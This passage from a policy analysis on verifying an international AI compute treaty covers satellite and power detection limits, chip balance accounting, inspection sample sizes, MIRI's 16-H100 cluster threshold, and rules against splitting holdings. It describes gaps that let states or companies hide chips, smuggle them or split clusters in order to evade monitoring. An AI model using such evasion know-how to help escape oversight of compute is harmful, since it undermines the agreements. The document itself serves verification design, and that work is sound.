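The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They thought their count above 10 megawatts was probably too low, because they lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese sites. They made no estimate for one megawatt, so Koopmanschap and Barten used the counts for the other two thresholds as lower and upper bounds. Inspecting every site once a year would take about five visits per working day for 1,325 sites and 120 for 30,000.

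The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the method might also work at 5 or 6. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the classifier wrongly flags other buildings, which also affects how useful it is for a search. If it flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

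Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single open-source analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Thermal images could show whether a site is running, because a busy data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. DataCentreNews UK reported that the satellite company SatVu can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building would cover about 160 pixels, but a 12-metre container would be three or four pixels long.

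Electricity records provide a separate check. A data centre draws power steadily, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But 10 megawatts of steady demand could also come from a paper mill, a large hospital or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts would resemble millions of ordinary business customers. Inspectors would also need electricity companies to cooperate, which a cheating state could prevent.

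### Hidden sites and unknown contents

All these limits are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. An owner could put 10,000 chips in a factory that already has cooling towers, or generate its own electricity to keep the site out of a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be hard to hide.

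An underground site would escape satellite detection. Governments already have ways of detecting underground construction, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using them to look for data centres. However, instruments that pick up vibration from fans and compressors have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

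*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for hidden data centres from the checking of declared ones. For the search, it relies mainly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images as a less robust supplement. Its proposals apply to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which need many employees and suppliers. It notes that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A site with 100 chips might need only a few trusted technicians.

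The computing power that fits below 10 megawatts is also growing as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. If other sites followed the same path, a 10-megawatt data centre would go from about 8,400 H100-equivalents to 22,900 while looking the same from above.

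Even when inspectors know where a data centre is, its power use gives only a rough idea of its contents. H100 servers drawing 237 megawatts would contain about 186,000 H100s, while B200 servers, which draw up to 14.3 kilowatts each, would provide about 302,000 H100-equivalents for the same power. Epoch AI narrows the range by combining satellite images with regulatory filings and information on which chips were available. Such an estimate could expose a declaration that was wrong by half, but it could not show that 5,000 chips were missing.

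404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres will be too obscure to find, and that the many below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. Satellites can usually recognise sites between 10 and 100 megawatts, so finding those depends largely on effort. But most data centres below 100 megawatts are also below 10 megawatts, where satellite detection becomes unreliable.

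### Chips made, sold and scrapped

Inspectors who cannot find a hidden building may still be able to notice that its chips are missing from the records. For each model of chip, a state's holdings at the end of a year should equal:

holdings at the start + chips made + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Suppose a state starts the year with 400,000 accelerators. It makes none, imports 150,000, exports 20,000 and scraps 30,000, so it should end the year with 500,000. If it declares 488,000, 12,000 chips are unaccounted for, enough to fill a data centre of more than 10 megawatts. The difference could come from bookkeeping errors or theft, but inspectors would know to ask about it even if they had not found an undeclared data centre.

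This check requires a declared total for chips. Factories and customs offices record chips, or servers from which inspectors can work out the number of chips, but not clusters, because clusters are not manufactured as units. If the same state declared only its large clusters, its entries might add up to 440,000 chips. Inspectors could not tell how many of the remaining 60,000 were in small holdings that the state did not have to declare and how many it was hiding. The state could fix this by also reporting the total number of chips outside its declared clusters, but it would have to count them first.

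Epoch AI could trace all but 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in its public estimates to particular companies without manufacturers' own records. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the untraced number to about a million, which they take as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power at just over 5%. This matches the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China, which is 5.5% of 20.2 million. A balance has to use physical counts of each model because 20,000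 missing H100-equivalents could be 20,000 H100s or fewer than 9,000 B200s.

Public estimates are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, and it counts chips on delivery to the immediate customer, which may be a server builder, so chips can enter the total weeks or months before anyone uses them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from its ownership estimates in April 2026 because it had also counted some of Oracle's chips under "Other" owners. That correction was almost as large as the entire holding attributed to China. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s would be 0.05% of the world total, so inspectors would need the manufacturers' shipping records to notice it.

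Large companies would be the easiest to check. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists the other kinds of owner, including dozens of neoclouds, government-backed projects, scientific laboratories and ordinary companies that buy their own hardware. A census would take the most work for these owners.

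### What customs records add

Customs records show where chips went, which ownership estimates often do not. Epoch AI's *AI chips* used these records in an October 2026 estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese share is about twice that in the ownership estimate, which left out smuggled chips.

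Smuggling could explain most of this difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the 1.12 million in legal holdings gives about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total. The match is only approximate because the two estimates cover different periods, and one counts chips by location while the other counts them by ownership. The range for smuggling alone is wide enough that a very large cluster could go uncounted. Indictments and investigative reports account for only about 300,000 H100-equivalents, near the bottom of the range.

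Inspectors can also compare one country's trade records with another's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $31,000 each, $3 billion would buy just under 100,000 H100s. The gap does not prove smuggling, since countries sometimes classify the same goods differently or leave out goods that only pass through their ports, but it gives inspectors a specific trade route to investigate.

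Researchers can occasionally use records to find purchases too small for satellites to detect. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes that had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had included the chips in much larger contracts. However, the Chinese government chose to make these records available and could stop publishing them.

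Records should become more useful as the stock of chips turns over. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the past two years' sales would always make up about 84% of all computing power ever sold. A state that started keeping complete records now would therefore have most of the world's computing power on record within two years, even if it never traced older chips.

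### Counting inside the building

Inspectors can count hardware at several levels inside a declared data centre. Counting cabinets is quick. The company with 1,000 H100 servers might have 334 cabinets with up to three servers in each, and an inspector could walk past all of them in a morning. The total would show whether the hall was roughly as full as the operator claimed, but an empty cabinet looks much like a full one if its door is closed.

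With the rack doors open, inspectors can count servers and read the builder's label on each one, but they cannot see how many accelerators are inside. The Super Micro case also showed that a labeled server can be a replica. To count the accelerators, a technician usually has to shut the server down, slide it out and remove the cover. Even then, heat sinks (metal fins that carry heat away) may hide the serial numbers on the accelerator modules.

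Software is faster, since the operator's management system can list every accelerator and its serial number within minutes, but a dishonest operator could alter the list. The electronic identity of recent chips is much harder to fake. A correct reply to an inspector's query shows that a genuine chip answered, but that chip could be in another building. An inspector could prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network and plugging a laptop directly into it, so that only the chips inside could answer.

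Power meters could help inspectors notice when a server has fewer chips than the operator declared. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, about 7% of the maximum for an eight-chip server. Normal workload changes affect a server's power use by more than that, so inspectors would have to run the same test program on each server. Even then, they could not tell from a meter which chip was missing.

### How many chips to check

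Inspectors do not need to check every chip. If they choose chips at random, a small sample can give them a good chance of finding at least one that is missing. Let N be the number of declared chips, d the number missing, and b the chance that inspectors are willing to accept of not finding any of the missing ones. The number they have to check is approximately:

n = (1 − b^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

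If inspectors check n out of N chips, the chance that they do not pick a particular missing chip is 1 − n/N. If they do not pick it, the chance that they also do not pick a second missing chip is 1 − n/(N − 1), because the n chips they check must then come from the other N − 1. The chance of not picking any of the d missing chips is the product of d such terms. The formula comes from replacing each denominator with the average, N − (d − 1)/2, setting the product equal to b and solving for n.

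Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of overlooking a shortfall. They need to check about 298 chips if 1,000 are missing, but about 17,100, or more than one in six, if only 16 are missing. The sample size depends mainly on the proportion missing, so inspectors would also need to check about 300 chips if a state declared a million and 10,000 were missing.

The table also covers the same 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers of eight. Opening a server means checking all eight chip positions.

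| What inspectors choose at random | What is missing | Checks for a 5% chance of failure | Checks for a 50% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 chips | 298 | 69 |
| Chips | 100 chips | 2,950 | 691 |
| Chips | 16 chips | 17,074 | 4,240 |
| Servers | 125 whole servers | 295 | 69 |
| Servers, opened | One chip from each of 1,000 servers | 36 | 9 |
| Servers, unopened | One chip from each of 1,000 servers | Never found | Never found |

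The 5% column would be too strict for some purposes. Inspectors who made 69 random checks every quarter would have a 50% chance of finding a shortfall of 1,000 chips on each visit. Over a year, their chance would rise to about 94% if the chips stayed missing and they drew a new random sample each time.

### How this compares with nuclear inspections

The IAEA works out its samples in the same way. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that it judges a sample by the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to supply a significant quantity of nuclear material. The IAEA also uses an approximation of the exact formula. An older American report, *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, derives upper and lower bounds on the sample size and tabulates many values of 1 − b^(1/d).

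Safeguards specialists also use a simpler version, n = N × (1 − b^(1/d)), which leaves out the correction for d. It gives 300 checks instead of 298 for the 1,000 missing chips, and 38 instead of 36 for the servers with one chip missing. The difference matters more in small groups. If 5 of 20 servers are missing, the simpler version gives 10 checks and the corrected one gives 9, which is the exact answer. When they are off, both versions give slightly too many checks.

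Drafters would need an equivalent of the significant quantity for AI hardware, which would depend on the capacity threshold that the parties choose. To detect 16 missing H100s, inspectors would have to sample 17,100 chips spread over about 9,700 of the 12,500 servers, which would be almost as laborious as a full count. If two inspectors took 20 minutes to open and check each server, they would need about 400 eight-hour days. A sample meant to detect 1,000 missing chips would take them about 12 days.

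### Choosing servers or chips

An operator who wants to remove 1,000 chips can take 125 whole servers or one chip from each of 1,000 servers. IAEA sampling plans have to allow for the same kind of choice. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who takes all the material from as few items as possible, since fewer altered items are harder to find in a random sample. For AI hardware, the equivalent is removing whole servers, and inspectors would need to check 295 servers to detect that, compared with 36 if the operator took one chip from each.

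Inspectors lose nothing by sampling servers instead of individual chips, as long as they open the servers. The 298 random chips in the first example would be in about 295 servers, and opening those servers is most of the work. Reading all eight positions in each one would take little longer and would almost certainly reveal that an operator had removed one chip from each of 1,000 servers. But this would work only if the declaration included the number of chips each server should contain.

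If inspectors count only chassis, an operator could remove one chip from each of 12,500 servers and still pass every inspection. Combining methods would take less work than opening every server. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training presentation, includes plans that use more than one method on the same group of items. In a data centre, inspectors could count all 12,500 chassis, query every chip electronically and open 295 randomly chosen servers to check that the answers came from the hardware inside.

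The formula also assumes that every item has the same computing power. The IAEA's plans make a similar assumption about the mass of nuclear material in each group of items. In a hall with 100,000 B200s, an operator would need to remove only 440 to gain 1,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors would need about 677 checks instead of 298. They should therefore divide a mixed hall by model and calculate a separate sample for each group. If the hall has only a few Cerebras machines, at about 126 H100-equivalents each, inspectors could check every one.

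Inspectors can also mistake a fake server for a real one. If they spotted only half of the replicas they examined, they would need about 600 checks to find at least one of 1,000 replicas with the same confidence. Testing whether each server runs would take longer than reading its label, but it could halve the number of servers they had to check.

Honest operators will sometimes fail a check too. If 100 of the 100,000 chips were away for repair and the operator had not updated the declaration, a sample of 298 would have about a one-in-four chance of including at least one missing chip. A sample of 17,100 would include about 17. The parties would have to agree on how quickly an operator must produce a missing chip or its repair records, and on how many unexplained absences would justify a full count.

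## Setting the capacity threshold

The declaration threshold and the number of chips inspectors must check both depend on the smallest holding the parties consider significant. Drafters can estimate the size of that holding from the training run they want to prevent.

### From a training run to a number of chips

The number of operations a cluster performs is:

operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

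Utilisation is the share of its theoretical speed that a chip reaches in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they consider realistic but optimistic, for 16 H100s computing in FP8. Together, the chips would perform 16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16, operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, above which MIRI's draft requires approval and monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24, the draft's upper limit.

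To find a threshold, drafters can rearrange the formula:

chips = operations ÷ (speed × utilisation × time)

They then have to decide how large a training run to tolerate and estimate how long a secret run could last before somebody noticed. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a 730-day run as "unprecedentedly long" and says others might detect it. The table uses the same assumptions about speed and utilisation, and the training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from four proposals.

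| Limit on one training run | H100s needed to reach it in three months | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI) | 128 | 32 | 16 |
| 10^25 (Global Compute Pause Button) | 1,280 | 320 | 160 |
| 10^27 (*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*) | 128,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |

Utilisation is hard to predict, and it considerably affects how many chips are needed. To perform 10^24 operations in a year, a developer would need 32 H100s at 50% utilisation and 53 at 30%.

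Newer chips can also compute in FP4, which uses four bits per number. Seven B200s total 15.9 H100-equivalents, so MIRI's draft would exempt them, but they could perform 10^24 FP4 operations in about a year. All of these would count towards the training limit, because the draft counts operations either in the format used or as their FP16 equivalent, whichever count is higher. FP4 operations are less precise, so a model trained with them might be less capable than one trained with the same number of FP8 operations.

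The two-year figure also assumes that the developer starts from nothing. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many of these are free to download. MIRI's draft therefore sets a lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. For this to take two years, the threshold would have to be 1.6 H100s.

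Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* include in a model's training total the operations that went into any earlier model it was built from and any model that produced its training data. This makes it harder to avoid a training limit by building on someone else's work. However, drafters should not use this total to calculate a cluster threshold, because a hidden cluster only has to perform the operations that the new model adds.

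### Why MIRI chose 16

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because it fits their training limits. Training runs of 10^22 operations would be possible on undeclared chips, but runs of 10^24 would be impractical. Scher and colleagues think the smaller runs probably pose minimal risk, as long as states also restrict research into better training methods. Models trained with about 10^22 operations have appeared harmless so far.

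The threshold of 16 H100s was also meant to leave ordinary people alone. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own them. MIRI's *Summary* says that a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory is about that size, so some universities would come close to the threshold.

A lower number would also make the search harder, and Scher and colleagues already expect difficulty in finding sites with fewer than 100 chips.

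They add that the threshold might still have to fall, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. A training run of 10^24 operations on 8 H100s would take four years, and one of 10^22 would take about two weeks. If the rule covered only clusters above 8, a laboratory could keep one eight-chip H100 server undeclared but would have to declare two. An eight-chip B200 server would exceed both thresholds.

The 1,280-gigabyte memory limit in MIRI's draft makes a large difference for slow chips with a lot of memory. An owner could have 106 H20s without exceeding the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but only 13 without exceeding the memory limit.

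### The proposals in H100-equivalents

Other proposals give their thresholds in operations per second. Dividing by the H100's FP16 speed of 989 trillion converts them to H100-equivalents, and dividing by its FP8 speed gives half as many.

| Text | Threshold | H100-equivalents at FP16 | H100s if FP8 speed counts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 16 | Declaration and monitoring |
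| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 operations a second | 101 | 51 | Licence |
| US export rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 758 | 758 | Export licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 operations a second | 1,010 | 506 | Extra verification |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 operations a second | 10,100 | 5,060 | Prohibition |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 operations a second | 101,000 | 50,600 | Prohibition for one AI system |

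A company with 80,000 H100s would be below a threshold of 10^20 operations a second in FP16, at 7.9 × 10^19, but well above it in FP8, at 1.6 × 10^20. The treaty therefore has to name the number format or set the threshold in total processing performance (TPP). A threshold of 10^20 FP16 operations a second would be a TPP of 1.6 billion.

Drafters should always state the unit alongside the number. MIRI's threshold is 15,824 trillion FP16 operations a second, which is also the TPP of a single H100. The numbers match because the threshold equals 16 H100s, and TPP multiplies operations per second by the bit length, which is 16 for FP16. Someone who read the threshold as a TPP would set it 16 times too low.

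The largest threshold in the table is about 6,300 times the smallest, mainly because the proposals have different training limits. *Keep the Future Human* would allow runs of up to 10^27 operations, 1,000 times MIRI's limit. A system running at that proposal's speed limit could complete such a run in 116 days, whereas 16 H100s would need two years to reach MIRI's limit. This difference in time accounts for the remaining factor of 6.3.

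### The case that 16 is too low

The largest training runs in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If an H100 performs 10^15 FP16 operations a second and runs at 50% utilisation, 16 of them would need about 1,980 years to repeat one of those runs, or about 990 years in FP8. Those runs did not cause a catastrophe, so a threshold of 16 H100s seems to restrict many harmless clusters. If the parties only wanted to make a run of that size take 50 years, and expected training methods to become ten times as efficient, they could allow about 64 H100s.

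Most of this disagreement is about the training limit. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is 1/500 of the largest runs in 2025 and below the total for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24. MIRI argues that the limit should be cautious because nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous model, and it admits that even 10^24 would be a gamble. It does not claim that today's models pose the kind of danger it is concerned about. States with other worries might choose a different limit. A government concerned about job losses, for example, might want to stop any model from becoming more capable than those already in use.

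Better training methods also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability. MIRI cites an estimate that this number falls by a factor of three each year, and says more recent data suggest a faster decline. At the estimated rate, in less than six years 10^24 operations would achieve what 5 × 10^26 achieved in 2025. Sixteen H100s would then need two years, instead of about 1,000, to train a model that matches the largest of 2025.

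The same trend would make any fixed threshold outdated. To keep the same level of protection, the parties would have to cut MIRI's threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. The last figure is less than the speed of two RTX 4090 gaming cards. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

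MIRI proposes restricting research on training methods so that the number of operations needed falls much more slowly. The case for a threshold of 16 depends heavily on whether that would work. The parties could probably allow larger clusters for many years if it did, but 16 would soon be too high if it failed.

### The case that nobody can enforce 16

Koopmanschap and Barten make the opposite criticism of low thresholds. They put the limit for satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times MIRI's threshold, and expect enforcement to get harder as chips and training methods improve. If inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they can monitor only the hardware that owners choose to show them. MIRI accepts much of this and says a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

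Raising the threshold to 10,000 H100s would make it easier to enforce but would give up MIRI's training limit. A cluster of that size could perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours and about 3 × 10^26 in a year. A threshold that satellites could enforce would therefore stop only training runs about as large as the largest in 2025.

A low threshold would still help somewhat against hidden clusters. If inspectors found 500 undeclared chips, the owner would already have broken the rules, and nobody would need to prove what the chips had computed. Honest owners would also report small clusters that satellites could not find. To deal with owners who don't report, Scher and colleagues suggest sales records, monitoring of the black market and police operations in which officers pose as buyers or sellers. Governments could also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored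 facilities. They could pay for broken chips too, so that nobody repaired them for use elsewhere.

These measures would work better against private owners than against a government hiding its own chips. For governments, Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and other countries' checks of supply records.

Some people object to the surveillance itself. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes critics who used phrases such as "global panopticon" for a plan to let the United States and China know where all AI chips are, and it rejects this description. The objection is stronger at lower thresholds, because more of the owners covered would be universities, small companies and eventually individuals.

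### Starting with the largest clusters

The parties could introduce the threshold in stages. Scher and colleagues give the example of requiring states to declare and centralise all data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, then those above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors would start with the sites that are easiest to find, and most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 set a precedent by leaving out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

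The risk is that owners of smaller sites would have time to hide their chips. In this example, someone with 50,000 H100s would have up to 40 days. An owner who used that time for training instead could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, 170 times MIRI's limit.

Under a more detailed schedule in an appendix to the draft, all owners above 16 H100-equivalents would have to report to their own government from the first day, and only finding and monitoring their clusters would happen in stages. Officials would also go to the largest data centres that day to stop anyone from removing chips.

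| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for finding and monitoring | Time to reach 10^24 operations, smallest cluster | Time, largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Hours or less |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | 117 days |

The deadlines closely match the time the smallest cluster in each group would need for a prohibited training run, but larger clusters in the same group could finish much sooner. A cluster of 9,000 H100s could complete a run in about 31 hours, more than eight days before its deadline. Narrower groups would shorten this gap, but inspectors would need to work faster.

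The schedule also conflicts with the draft's main text, which gives states 120 days to locate and centralise every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The drafters could give owners 120 days to report and move their clusters, and give governments two years to search for unreported ones.

### Who may change the threshold

The parties will almost certainly need to change the threshold over time, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends a mechanism for updating such thresholds. There is less agreement on how to set them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements and found general support for involving several kinds of stakeholders in setting thresholds. The experts were divided on the role of limits on training operations, and MIRI's threshold for clusters depends on such limits.

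Under MIRI's draft, a technical body headed by a Director-General would test newly trained models to check whether the thresholds still made sense, and would propose changes to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Either country could veto a change. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

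An emergency change might therefore expire before it affected any declarations. States update their registers only every 90 days, so if the Director-General cut the threshold from 16 to 8 the day after an update, the cut could expire two months before the next update. A separate deadline, such as ten days to report newly covered clusters, would fix this.

The veto also favours the existing threshold. If China wanted to lower it and the United States refused, it would stay at 16, even if better training methods had made 16 too high. The parties could instead agree that the threshold falls by a set amount each year unless both vote to keep it. This would put pressure on whichever state wanted more time, but it could also force owners to declare small clusters that posed no risk.

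The draft also requires a review conference every three years, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge may be too slow for AI. If the operations needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, they would fall by a factor of 27 between conferences. *Keep the Future Human* proposes an international agency that could lower its limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers showed that larger systems were safe.

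## Preventing holdings from being split below the threshold

A size threshold gives owners a reason to keep each set of chips below it. Under MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a company with 80 H100s in one hall would have to declare them. If it put one eight-chip server in each of ten cities and did not connect them, it would own the same number of chips but have nothing to declare. A lower threshold would reduce the size of the sets that could go undeclared, but owners would still have an incentive to split their holdings.

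Splitting is a concern because networks of hardware sets below the threshold could still support prohibited training, as Rahman (2026) concluded in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI study. But many owners have small sets for ordinary reasons. A university might have a server in each of four departments because each department bought its own. Rules against splitting have to stop owners who divide their hardware to avoid declaring it, without treating owners like the university as cheats.

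### Making splitting an offence

Many countries require banks to report large cash transactions, and some customers split a payment to avoid the report. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this practice, known as structuring, to dividing a large AI job. Governments generally respond by having banks look for related transactions and by making it an offence to split payments to avoid a report, even if the money is legal. A prosecutor then has to prove why the customer split the payment.

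Scher and colleagues include a similar rule in MIRI's draft. States must not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to escape coverage, and nobody may rotate small sets of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The rule would let a government act against an owner without proving that the chips had trained anything.

Purpose is hard to prove. If a university sells one of its three H100 servers, its total falls from 24 H100-equivalents to 16. Whether the sale is a breach might depend on whether the university wanted to escape monitoring or needed the money. Drafters could settle most cases without proof of motive by requiring any owner who drops below the threshold to report where the chips went. The rule may also not apply to a buyer who spreads purchases over several sites from the start, because it refers to chips that "would have been classified" as a covered cluster. The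 treaty could cover this by banning the acquisition of chips in separate sets to avoid declaration.

Chip sellers are less able than banks to detect splitting, because a bank sees every later payment through an account, whereas a seller sees only one sale. However, an investigator who finds a chip can usually trace it by its serial number, which is much harder with cash.

### Adding up everything one owner has

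A treaty could apply the threshold to all the chips under common ownership or control. The company with ten servers in ten cities would then have 80 H100-equivalents, five times the threshold, and could not get below it by moving servers between its own buildings.

A company could stay below the threshold by dividing its servers among ten subsidiaries, so the rule would have to combine the holdings of companies under common control and define control. Counting every company in which the parent holds more than half the shares would be simple, but the holdings of a joint venture owned equally by two partners would not count toward either partner's total. The definition would also have to cover control by contract or through relatives and nominees.

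Sellers could collect much of the evidence. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters ask high-risk customers for their parent companies, shareholding percentages, directors and "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control a business. Commercial platforms would compare the answers with public records. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective, and warn that a platform with incomplete data may miss a sophisticated buyer behind a complex corporate structure. US guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

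Rahman also recommends forensic accounting. If ten supposedly independent companies paid for their servers from one bank account, an auditor would have good reason to treat them as one owner.

Adding up chips by owner would also catch companies that have not split their holdings. A retailer with 17 shops and one H100 in each would exceed the threshold, although nobody would seriously suspect it of training a large model. It would be reasonable to make such an owner declare how many chips it has and their addresses, without making it move them into a monitored facility.

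### Counting sets that work together

MIRI's definition already covers chips that work together, wherever they are, so a network of small sets was illegal under the original draft. But it is difficult to prove that the sets are connected. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". A small set is lawful on its own, so if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it belonged to a larger network.

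Drafters could make rules against splitting easier to enforce by requiring anyone with two or more sets of hardware to state in writing whether the sets share work. Inspectors who later found a contract or network record that contradicted the statement could act on the false statement alone. The requirement would do little against an owner who had hidden the other sets.

### A second limit for memory

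In April 2026, MIRI added memory to its definition of a covered cluster. Previously, a set of accelerators counted if its speed exceeded 16 H100-equivalents. It now also counts if its total memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s.

A speed limit restricts how much arithmetic a set can do in a year, but not the size of the model it can hold. A set with enough memory for a whole model depends less on fast links to other chips. MIRI's original definition relied partly on slow links to keep separate sets from being useful together, so large memories weakened it.

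Fifty of the larger, 80-gigabyte A100 chips have a combined TPP of 249,600, about 1.4% below the threshold of 253,184. Their combined memory is 4,000 gigabytes, more than three times the new limit. Under the speed test alone, an owner could have kept all fifty undeclared. With the memory test, they count as a covered cluster, and the owner could keep only 16 undeclared.

The table gives the largest number of each chip that one set could contain without becoming a covered cluster.

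| Chip | Memory per chip | Limit by speed | Limit by memory | Number allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A100, larger version | 80 GB | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| A100, smaller version | 40 GB | 50 | 32 | 32 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 47 | 53 | 47 |

The memory limit makes no difference to H100s or RTX 4090s, so it adds no burden for people with gaming computers. Apart from the H20, it mainly affects older chips. Three eight-chip A100 servers have the combined speed of only 7.6 H100s but 1,920 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory that has them would now have to declare them.

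The treaty must specify how to measure memory, because published figures for the same chip can differ. Seven B200s with 192 gigabytes each have 1,344 gigabytes and exceed the limit. NVIDIA's specifications for its own eight-chip B200 system list 1,440 gigabytes, or 180 per chip, which would give seven chips 1,260 gigabytes and leave them exempt. The treaty also uses the term "accelerator memory", while MIRI describes the limit as one on high-bandwidth memory. Drafters should choose one term, because many workstation cards have a lot of ordinary memory.

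MIRI claims that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and multiplies the number of sets needed by five. These are rough estimates from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales. Doubling the cost might stop a company but would be less of an obstacle for a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a hypothetical 30% cost penalty as well within the budget of a state that wanted to cheat.

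The number of sets probably matters more than the cost. If each set had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that none would be found that year would be about 60% with 10 sets but under 8% with 50. Real chances would not be independent, since one careful organiser could make every site harder to find.

### Records of sales and small holdings

The sales monitoring proposed in MIRI's draft would detect splitting only if one agency received every notice and added up each buyer's purchases. If a buyer bought eight H100s from each of four resellers, each reseller would report a sale of half the threshold, but the buyer would have 32 chips, twice the threshold.

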